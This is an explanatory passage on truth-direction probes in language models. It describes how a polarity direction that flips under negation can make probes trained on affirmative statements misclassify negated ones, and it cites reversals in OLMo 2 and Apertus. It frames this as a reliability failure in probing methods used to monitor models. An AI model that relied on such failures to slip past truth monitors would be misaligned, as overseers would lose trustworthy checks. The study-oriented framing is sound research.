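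Researchers separate the two by using true and false versions of each fact, both with and without negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds the direction from false to true separately for affirmative and negated statements. The sum of these directions gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives a "polarity" direction that reverses under negation. For statements about cities, the polarity direction corresponds to the match.

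*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. If we take general truth as a, and use 0.1 for A² and 0.38 for X², the margin formula gives -0.58 at layer 7. A probe trained at that layer on affirmative statements would therefore usually misclassify negated ones.

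*Represented but misread* (2026) observed such a reversal in two language models before fine-tuning. It measured d', the average probe score of true statements minus that of false ones, in standard deviations. A negative d' means that false statements scored higher on average. When probes trained on simple statements were tested on negated ones, d' was -1.28 in OLMo 2 and -1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the values were +0.69 and +3.05.

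The models' own answers to negated statements also became correct after fine-tuning, although other probes could separate true from false negated statements almost perfectly before it. When every statement is negated, a probe can separate them by reading the match and reversing the answer, so its success does not show that the model had computed whether the statements were true.

The change in sign supports a hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It also means that a probing method that passes a test on one model may still be unsafe for another.

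Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes this particular ambiguity, because then only truth fits all the labels. Researchers cannot vary every feature a model might represent, but they can vary those most likely to change in use and test the probe on values absent from the training data.
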